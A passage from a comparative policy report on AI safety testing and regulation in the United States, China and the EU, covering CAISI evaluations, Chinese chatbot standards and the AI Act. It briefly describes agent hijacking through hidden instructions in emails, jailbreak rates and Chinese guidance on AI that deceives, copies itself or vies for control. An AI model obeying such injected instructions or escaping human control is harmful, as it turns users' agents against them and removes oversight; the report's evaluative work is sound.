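TRAINS gives the centre access to expertise that a small standards office lacks. Its members jointly design tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model do harm. Their work covers subjects including cyber attacks, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear weapons, which have their own secrecy rules. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The founding members included no agency for consumer protection, labour or civil rights, although NIST named public safety as one of the task force's aims.

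Biden's officials created TRAINS seven months before Lutnick renamed the institute, so the turn towards national security began under the old name. The agreements with companies changed similarly, more in their stated purpose than in how they worked. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* promised "safe and trustworthy AI innovation for all".

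On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to follow Lutnick's directions and Trump's AI plan. Anthropic and OpenAI had also updated their terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

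The companies often hand over versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, because testers learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses a question about a pathogen. Staff from other agencies can join the testing, some of which can take place in classified settings. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

NIST names two uses for the results. Companies can use them to improve their products voluntarily, which helps their customers and anyone a misused model might harm, but the agreements give the centre no power to stop a release. Officials can use them to learn about AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition", which is useful to the state but not obviously to anyone else.

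### An assessment of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 the centre published a comparison of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download, with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

| Measure | Result | Who has most use for it |
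|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed attackers 12 times as often as US frontier models | Users |
| Jailbreaking | The same model answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models | Possible victims of misuse |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading ones | Users and US strategists |
| Cost | One US model did similar work for 35% less | Users and US companies |
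| Capability | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | Users and US strategists |
| Adoption | Downloads had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025 | US strategists |

Agent hijacking is the clearest danger to users. If someone asks an AI agent to sort their email, an attacker can send them a message with hidden instructions, which a hijacked agent follows. In the centre's simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model ignores its safeguards, and the people harmed are third parties.

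The test for party narratives is harder to classify. According to iHLS, the centre asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics. Someone researching Chinese history would benefit from knowing which answers repeat official propaganda. But the mandate covers malign influence only from adversaries' systems, so it gives the centre no reason to test whether American models repeat false claims from Washington.

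In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which it had tested with a larger set of questions. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Such censorship mostly affects people who read Chinese, many of whom live in China, and the American mandate was not written to protect them.

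Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The centre's own findings are more mixed. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) noted that the cheaper American model of 2025 was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) found that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. The centre published this result although it was awkward for an administration that wanted American AI to dominate. That is good evidence that politics did not decide the centre's measurements, though it may still have influenced what the centre measured.

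The 2026 report also estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The centre's method, called item response theory, comes from the design of examinations. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The centre chose the scores that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then put them on a scale where each extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

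Knowing how many months Chinese models trail American ones can help people who defend computer networks, but not someone choosing a chatbot. If a closed American model can attack a company's network today, a Chinese model with the same skill may be available for anyone to download in about eight months, and nobody will be able to recall it.

By summer 2026 the centre's reports focused more on security and less on influence. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, has no test for party narratives and no download figures. To test for hijacking, the centre picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation, and none of them worked on GLM-5.2. Not every Chinese model therefore shares the weakness DeepSeek showed in 2025. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved writing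 exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

The same month, the centre worked with its British counterpart on another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The two institutes have different mandates, but they were able to run the same cyber attack tests and publish one report.

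### Money and directors

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). With so little money, it is unlikely to have staff to spare for subjects outside its mandate. OpenAI, whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

The institute has also had trouble keeping a director. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* reports that Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as its first. NBC News's *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* reports that Kelly left in February 2025. That month the new administration included the institute in its mass dismissals of recently hired federal staff. Vice President JD Vance also told a summit in Paris that month that the future of AI would not be "won by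 hand-wringing about safety". Axios could not tell whether officials had targeted the institute because of its subject or because new employees were the easiest to fire.

In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, as the centre's director and reportedly pushed him out after four days. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned a few months later. In November 2026 the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

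### The five answers

1. The mandate protects the American state first, along with the position of American AI companies. Users of the tested models also benefit, including those abroad, but they are not its main concern.
2. The harms in scope are cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, hidden backdoors and foreign influence. Loss of control fits the wording if it threatens national security. Losing ground to China also counts as a harm.
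3. The companies decide whose judgment their public models follow. For models that the government buys, the heads of agencies have a say in what counts as neutral.
4. The mandate leaves out discrimination, fake content and emotional dependence on chatbots. It also leaves out any use of AI by the American government against its own citizens.
5. Officials and the companies see the results of tests before release. The public has seen much less. Since June 2025 the assessments of individual models on the centre's list of publications have all been about Chinese ones, with American models serving only as a comparison, and ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing such reports.

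## China: political security and loss of control in one set of rules

A company must normally test a chatbot and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. The CAC can fine a company or shut down its service, whereas British and American testers depend on agreements with companies. The tests cover sexist answers, leaks of private data and calls to overthrow the socialist system. Separate, non-binding guidance deals with AI that escapes human control.

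### Anquan and political security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so translators have to choose between the two. The drafters of China's main chatbot standard used "security" in its English title. Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly chose "safety" because the drafters were more concerned with unforeseen problems than with sabotage, according to a note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Either word can mislead readers, who may overlook the ban on political speech under "safety" or the clauses on children and privacy under "security". According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a draft standard on training data defines *anquan* to include people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation and the censorship of criticism of Communist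 Party rule.

Xi Jinping set out a doctrine of "holistic national security" in 2014, and the National Security Law adopted it a year later. The doctrine extends security beyond armies and borders to the economy, culture, technology and other areas. It treats the people's security as the purpose of national security and political security as its foundation. Political security means, above all, the leadership of the Communist Party and the survival of the socialist system, so it is very close to regime security. Party officials hold that the two aims do not conflict, because the people cannot be secure unless the Party governs. But the law's definition of national security lists the state's political power before sovereignty, territory and the welfare of the people.

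### From Article 4 to 31 risks

The CAC and six other departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before release, as Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to the Central European Institute of Asian Studies.

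In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cyber security standards, turned the article into measurable requirements. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is a translation of that document, TC260-003. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 with the same 31 risks and the same main pass marks:

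| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Physical and mental health, privacy, reputation | 20 |
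| Services with higher safety needs | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

GB/T marks a recommended standard, so the standard is not legally binding, but in practice companies can hardly avoid it. A company applying to register has to submit its data-labelling rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise explainer based on the 2024 draft.

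Bit Wise concludes that political censorship is the standard's "bottom line". The keyword rules support this, since they require at least 200 keywords for each risk to socialist values, 100 for each kind of discrimination and none for the other categories. The question bank is more balanced, with at least 450 questions on discrimination and 400 on socialist values. The Chinese test must therefore cover discrimination, which ministers removed from UK AISI's scope and the American mandate leaves out.

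### How a provider shows compliance

Suppose a company has built a text chatbot that works in Chinese and English. Before collecting data from a website, its staff check a random sample, and they check again afterwards. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, they may not use the source. The company also prepares:

- a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week
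- at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, which it updates every month
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, about socialist values and discrimination
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs.

It then runs the tests in CSET's translation of the 2025 standard. The results in the last column are invented.

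| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 97% |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% acceptable | 98.5% |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 93% |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 91.5% |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%) |
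| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 18 refused (6%) |

This model fails because it refuses too many harmless questions. The company could train it on examples of acceptable answers and test it again. If it then refused 12 of the 300 questions, or 4%, it would pass. Because of the limit on refusals, a company cannot comply by making its model refuse all political questions. The company has to train the model to answer questions about China's political system acceptably.

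The 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks together, so some harms carry little weight. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 20 about danger to people's physical or mental health, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A model could fail all ten and lose only one percentage point. A model that fails on subversion would face a further check, because the refusal test must cover subversion but need not cover health.

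Developers run these tests themselves or hire a testing firm, and the draft did not require them to try to trick the model into a forbidden answer. Bit Wise reports that a company might be able to hide training data that breaks the rules. But regulators also test models before release, and provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to reach a refusal rate of at least 97%.

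### What Chinese models refuse to answer

In a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* study, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in 2023 or 2025 depending on the model. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

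Some models gave false answers instead of refusing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu scored.

These figures do not prove that regulation caused the difference, because training data can also carry a government's views into a model. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found more than three million Chinese-language documents in a public training dataset. American models, including versions of Claude and GPT, could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated Chinese media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%.

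Two of Pan and Xu's comparisons suggest that training data is only part of the explanation. Chinese models refused far more often than American ones in English as well as in Chinese, and the gap was smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect, though Pan and Xu note that its academic origins may explain its lower refusal rate.

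*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In March 2025 the researchers put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbot services, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and repeated each test five times. They also intercepted the data sent between the services and their browser to compare what the company's server sent with what a user saw.

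In response to the question "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen's server sent a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw a warning about inappropriate content instead. A separate filter removed the answer after the model had written it, so a gap in the training data cannot explain the warning.

In simplified Chinese, Baidu's service blocked 61 of the 80 questions at least once, Kimi 39, DeepSeek 30, Qwen 24 and Doubao 5. Experts chose the questions to provoke censorship, so these figures do not show how often the services block ordinary questions. The researchers counted only blocking by filters outside the model, not refusals by the model itself, so Doubao may censor more than its low figure suggests.

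### Loss of control, weapons and social harms

In 2024 TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could help make malware or biological and chemical weapons. It set no test for these dangers, and the requirements of the 2025 national standard omit the warning. TC260 returned to the subject in September 2025 in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guidance document covering nearly 30 risks.

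TC260 wrote that it could not rule out AI one day acquiring resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and "vying with humanity for control" (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). The committee recommended that people keep the final decision at critical stages and have emergency switches for extreme situations. It also warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to exclude sensitive material on them from training data.

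The social harms in Framework 2.0 include falling demand for labour, emotional dependence on human-like chatbots, and computing centres' use of electricity and water. TC260 also worried that AI could upend conventional views on employment, childbirth and education, and so challenge "the traditional social order". That concern is harder to count as protecting people, because someone who changes their mind about having children has not necessarily been harmed.

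Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the framework guards national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. In practice these aims often coincide. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's. Chinese work on loss of control therefore provides little evidence of the government's motive, as with UK AISI's research on the same problem.

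A year later the committee turned to AI agents, and its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on managing their risks. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and asks whether people will be able to predict and control the speed and direction of its progress. TC260 still describes promoting innovation as its first priority.

The 2026 framework is also guidance, not law. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview from state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick regulators can use to measure companies. Researchers who helped prepare it want companies to assess themselves, outside bodies to verify the results and regulators to make spot checks. Some of these tests are not yet routine. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that China urgently needed routine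 professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

The CAC therefore has detailed pass marks for political answers but little comparable for loss of control. Sheehan and Singer likewise find that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. They expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, and there is some precedent for this. TC260 mapped out the standards needed to apply the first framework within months of its release, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025.

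### The Cybersecurity Law, the safety association and social protections

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI. Most of the article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical rules, monitoring risks and strengthening safety supervision, but sets no test that a model must pass. Another amendment adds Party leadership and the holistic security doctrine to the law's general principles. Authorities use this law and others to punish breaches of the Interim Measures, so the principles and the chatbot rules are part of the same legal system.

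China's nearest equivalent to UK AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions launched in 2025. It is separate from the regulator that registers chatbots. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs compared its role with those of the British and American institutes but expected a new world AI organisation to replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The association's existence shows that China wanted a partner for foreign institutes, but it is poor evidence of what Chinese testers look for. The CAC's standards are much better evidence of that.

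Some Chinese rules protect people even when state security is not at stake. Under the 2025 standard, a chatbot suitable for children must let guardians limit how long children use it and must not sell children services unsuitable for their age. Any chatbot must also give users a convenient way to stop the company from training on their messages, such as one that takes no more than four clicks. Since March 2022, platforms that use algorithms to assign jobs, such as food delivery services, have had to protect workers' pay and rest.

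TC260 has also published ethical guidelines, TC260-005. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) lists nine principles, including human well-being, the right to life, fairness, privacy and human control. These principles closely match the aim of general welfare, but they are far less specific than the chatbot tests.

### What military writers ask of AI

Chinese officers and military scholars writing in the army's newspaper and in defence journals ask for AI systems that commanders can control, that work reliably in battle and that obey the Party. The demand for obedience follows from the Party's claim to "absolute leadership" over the People's Liberation Army. Any army needs reliable weapons, and fewer malfunctions would also spare civilians, but loyalty to the Party protects the people in power. A system that refused an order to fire on peaceful protesters would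 fail the loyalty requirement, even though it would be safer for citizens.

There is little evidence of how the army applies these ideas. An article may express its writer's hopes or repeat an approved slogan, so it doesn't establish what engineers have been ordered to do. The army publishes no standard for weapons like the one for chatbots, which sets test questions and pass marks. China's diplomats have called for people to keep control of weapon systems, including in a 2021 paper for United Nations talks, but that was a negotiating position and did not describe Chinese equipment.

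### Separating the Party from the state

One way to separate regime security from state security is to ask what would still be dangerous if a different party governed China. Instructions for making nerve gas would be, so rules against them serve the state and its residents. An accurate account of Liu Xiaobo's imprisonment would threaten, at most, the present leadership. The rule on separatism can serve either kind of security. It would cover help with planning an armed uprising, which endangers territory and lives, but it could also cover a factual answer about what a Taiwanese politician believes.

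Party officials could reply that the Party's rule holds the country together, so protecting it protects everyone. That argument has some force as a reason to block calls to violence, but it does not justify removing a correct answer to the question of who leads China. Qwen's operators may have blocked more than the CAC wanted, but a company that faces closure for saying too much has a reason to be overcautious. Of the British, American and Chinese programmes, China's chatbot rules most clearly serve regime security. They also reach further than the American order against "woke AI", which applies only to models that federal agencies buy.

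The rules also protect the state, and they protect users from discrimination, invasions of privacy and bad medical advice. They therefore cover a broader range of harms than the American mandate does. The frameworks add weapons, loss of control, unemployment and emotional dependence, but only as guidance.

Public chatbots must follow the CAC's judgment of what is acceptable. Companies interpret that judgment when they write test questions and train data labelers. In its loss-of-control guidance, TC260 asks for "humans" to have the final say but doesn't specify which humans.

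The largest omission is the government's own use of AI. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public, so they do not limit a police force that builds a system to read citizens' messages. The 2025 standard mentions chatbot services used for public security and "social governance", but it requires only protective measures that suit the risk and gives citizens no protection against the police. Companies must also monitor what users type, and must announce that they may suspend anyone who repeatedly enters illegal or unhealthy information.

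Regulators see the companies' test questions, while the public sees mainly the standards and the names of registered services. Even the standards have become harder to obtain because TC260 has often delayed publishing them, according to CSET (2025). Users also learn little from the chatbots. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A tourist who got that reply could not tell whether the cause was censorship or a fault.

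## The European Union: a rights-based law that leaves out defence and national security

Like China, the European Union (EU) has binding rules for AI, but the main stated aim of the EU's rules is to protect people's health, safety and rights. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a stronger claim to serve general welfare than the British, American or Chinese efforts. However, it does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not protect people from an intelligence service's AI.

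### The Act's purpose and its bans

Article 1, reproduced in *CHAPTER I* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, promises "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights", including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. It also mentions the EU's internal market, the uptake of AI and support for innovation, but not the security of any state. The commercial aims partly reflect the EU's limited powers. Its members let it regulate the internal market but gave it no general power to legislate for human welfare, so lawmakers based most of the Act on the power to regulate the market.

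The Act bans the uses of AI that lawmakers considered worst, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems and leaves most other systems alone. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain the original eight bans:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
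- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause such harm
- social scoring that penalises people for unrelated behaviour, or out of proportion to what they did
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
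- inferring race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data such as faces
- identifying people live in public places for police purposes, for instance by face recognition, with some exceptions.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to add two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material.

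Several of these bans limit what a government may do to its own residents. A city council, for example, may not run a social scoring scheme. The British, American and Chinese programmes largely leave out such limits, which are the best evidence that the Act is more than a security measure described in the language of rights.

The Act's approach to bias is also very different from that of British ministers, who removed bias from UK AISI's scope. The amending regulation calls detecting and correcting bias "a substantial public interest" and lets developers process sensitive personal data for that purpose under strict conditions.

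Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its annual global turnover for breaking a ban, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that a year after the original bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action.

### What "exclusively" means

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation sells or uses them. A private contractor gathering intelligence for a spy agency is therefore exempt. The Act does apply to a system that an army lends to a humanitarian operation, and to any product with even one civilian or police purpose.

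The European Commission follows the EU's Court of Justice in defining national security as protecting "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society", including against terrorism and other activities that could seriously destabilise a country. The definition does not cover road safety or the running of the courts.

In practice, the government that wants to use a system is the first to decide what the system's purpose is. The Commission and national authorities oversee the exclusion, and the Court makes the final decision if a case reaches it. A case may take a long time to get there, because people rarely learn that an intelligence service has used AI on them.

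Suppose a company makes a camera system that recognises faces as people walk past and offers it to a police force and an intelligence service.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company offers one product to both | Yes | The company must meet the Act's requirements |
| The police scan a town square live | Yes | Illegal, except to find certain victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects of certain crimes |
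| The intelligence service, or its contractor, scans the same square to gather intelligence | No | The Act sets no conditions |
| The company makes a separate version only for the intelligence service | No | The Act sets no requirements for that version |
| The police borrow the separate version for a week | Yes | The police must check that it complies before using it |

Even when an exception applies, the police need a national law that permits the scan and, as a rule, prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Someone might pass the same camera in the square on two days and have these protections only on the day the police were using it.

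### Arguments about the exclusion

The main argument for the exclusion is that the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Slovenia made a second argument, about military AI, in 2021 while it chaired the council of national governments. According to the ECNL (2022), a group that campaigns for civil society's rights, Slovenia argued in its draft that public international law was the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

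The EU treaties explain why the AI Act exempts defence and national security, but they may not justify how broad the exemption is. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the exemption conflicts with a 2020 ruling by the Court of Justice. The Court held that the national security exception in EU law covers only purely governmental activity, so EU law still applies when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers. Article 2(3) of the AI Act also exempts private contractors, so a future ruling could narrow it. The argument from international law is convincing for battlefield weapons, but much less so for surveillance cameras in peacetime.

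Rights groups fear that governments will stretch the exclusion to cover matters such as border control, and that police will use it to get round the bans, a concern that Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* also notes. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by placing all police work within the Act, along with the activities of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency. But the guidelines are not binding, and national security is hard to separate from public security, which police protect. According to the Court, a threat to national security is especially serious and is present or foreseeable, whereas risks to public security are general and permanent. A company selling a product can hardly apply that test.

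Vogiatzoglou also cites Pegasus, phone-hacking software whose targets in Europe included journalists and opposition politicians, as an example of governments stretching the definition of national security to avoid oversight. That precedent makes the rights groups' fear reasonable and suggests that an exclusion meant for state security could also serve regime security.

Some objections remain even where the Act covers police systems. Statewatch's *Cop out* argues that AI may give discriminatory policing "a veneer of technical objectivity", and that removing bias from the software does not change how the police behave.

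Other critics doubt that the exclusion can work cleanly. The American think tank CNAS (2024) called exempting militaries "easier said than done". One difficulty is that much useful AI starts as a commercial product and reaches armies later. Vogiatzoglou expects companies with both civilian and security customers to need two versions of a product, one of which complies with the Act, but thinks a separate security version may not be profitable. If so, many security agencies would buy compliant products, and the exclusion would matter less than rights groups fear. Military AI can also move into civilian use. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius notes that some European companies develop military AI while also supplying law enforcement.

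Security services are still subject to some laws. EU data protection rules apply when, for example, an internet provider originally collected the data. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security.

The Council of Europe, the larger and separate organisation behind that convention, has since agreed a Framework Convention on AI that does exempt national security. Verfassungsblog calls this particularly hard to justify given the older treaty. The new convention restates governments' existing duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so they remain liable if a security service's use of AI breaches those duties. The EU's division of powers cannot explain the exemption, because states negotiated the treaty outside the EU. Governments evidently wanted to keep their security services free of AI rules, whether or not EU law required it.

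### The Code of Practice for the largest models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition that Emergo by UL quotes describes this as a risk specific to highly capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on areas such as public health, safety, public security or fundamental rights. The Act therefore protects public security as one of several interests.

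The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who drafted the safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Those rules are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, a company identifies its model's systemic risks, works out how each might cause harm, tests the model and estimates the danger. It then compares the result with criteria it wrote in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

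Companies must always assess four risks, which CSET lists:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation.

This list closely resembles those of the security programmes. UK AISI studies all four subjects, the American testing centre's mandate includes cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and China's guidance covers weapons and loss of control. The EU's drafters started from health, safety and rights but chose much the same dangers, so the list is weak evidence of whom the Code is for.

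The Code also requires companies to draw up their own list of possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, societal well-being and democratic processes (ALLAI, 2025). Discrimination could qualify, whereas the American mandate excludes it unless it threatens national security.

But a company decides for itself, at least at first, whether a risk outside the four listed risks is systemic. The drafters also wanted the Commission to limit these duties to risks specific to the most capable models. Bias in hiring is not specific to them, since much simpler models can be biased too. If companies and the Commission read the Code that narrowly, it will work much like a security programme, although the law behind it protects rights.

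### France's evaluation institute

France launched its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) in January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, part of the prime minister's office, steers it together with the government's business directorate. Its four members are the national testing laboratory LNE, the cyber security agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, a government centre that analyses digital platforms. According to LNE (2025), the institute has two purposes, national security and public trust.

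The French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) presented INESIA as a way to create trust and called it a first in Europe, although Britain had set up its institute more than a year earlier. A defence secretariat steers INESIA, which suggests a state-security aim, but INESIA's members are mostly civilian. One of them, LNE, had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in fields such as language, images and robotics. France thus has a rights-based AI law but has put defence officials in charge of testing.

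France has also used the freedom the treaties leave it. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the armed forces minister declared defence AI an essential security interest in June 2026, citing rapid changes in warfare and the need to be ready for a possible major conflict by 2030. The AI Act already excluded systems used only for defence, so the declaration did not change the Act's scope.

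### Duties in force and duties delayed

The 2026 regulation left some parts of the Act on schedule and postponed others. In early December 2026 the position was:

| Rules | Status |
|---|---|
| Original eight bans | In force since February 2025, with enforcement possible since August 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | In force since August 2026; since 2 December for systems already on the market |
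| Bans on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and face recognition | Delayed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Delayed to August 2028 |

Lawmakers attributed the delays to technical standards and national compliance authorities that were not ready. But the delays mainly affect the parts of the Act that deal with everyday harm to individuals. A company must already assess whether its frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, while the maker of a biased hiring system has another year before the high-risk requirements apply. The company in the face-recognition example also has until then, although the ban on most live scanning by police already applies.

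### Whose safety and whose judgment

The Act protects people in the EU, whatever their nationality. People elsewhere benefit if a company makes a model safer for all its customers. But the bans apply to systems sold or used in the EU, and they do not clearly stop a European company from selling a banned system to a foreign government.

The EU covers the widest range of harms of the four programmes, from weapons and cyber attacks to discrimination, manipulation and surveillance. The developer of a general-purpose model decides whose judgment the model must follow, which the EU does not specify, and makes the first decision about which risks are acceptable. Latvijas Banka notes that the Commission can evaluate the model itself, demand corrections and impose sanctions. UK AISI cannot compel a company to do anything.

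The largest omission is AI used only for defence or national security, which the EU at least states openly in the law.

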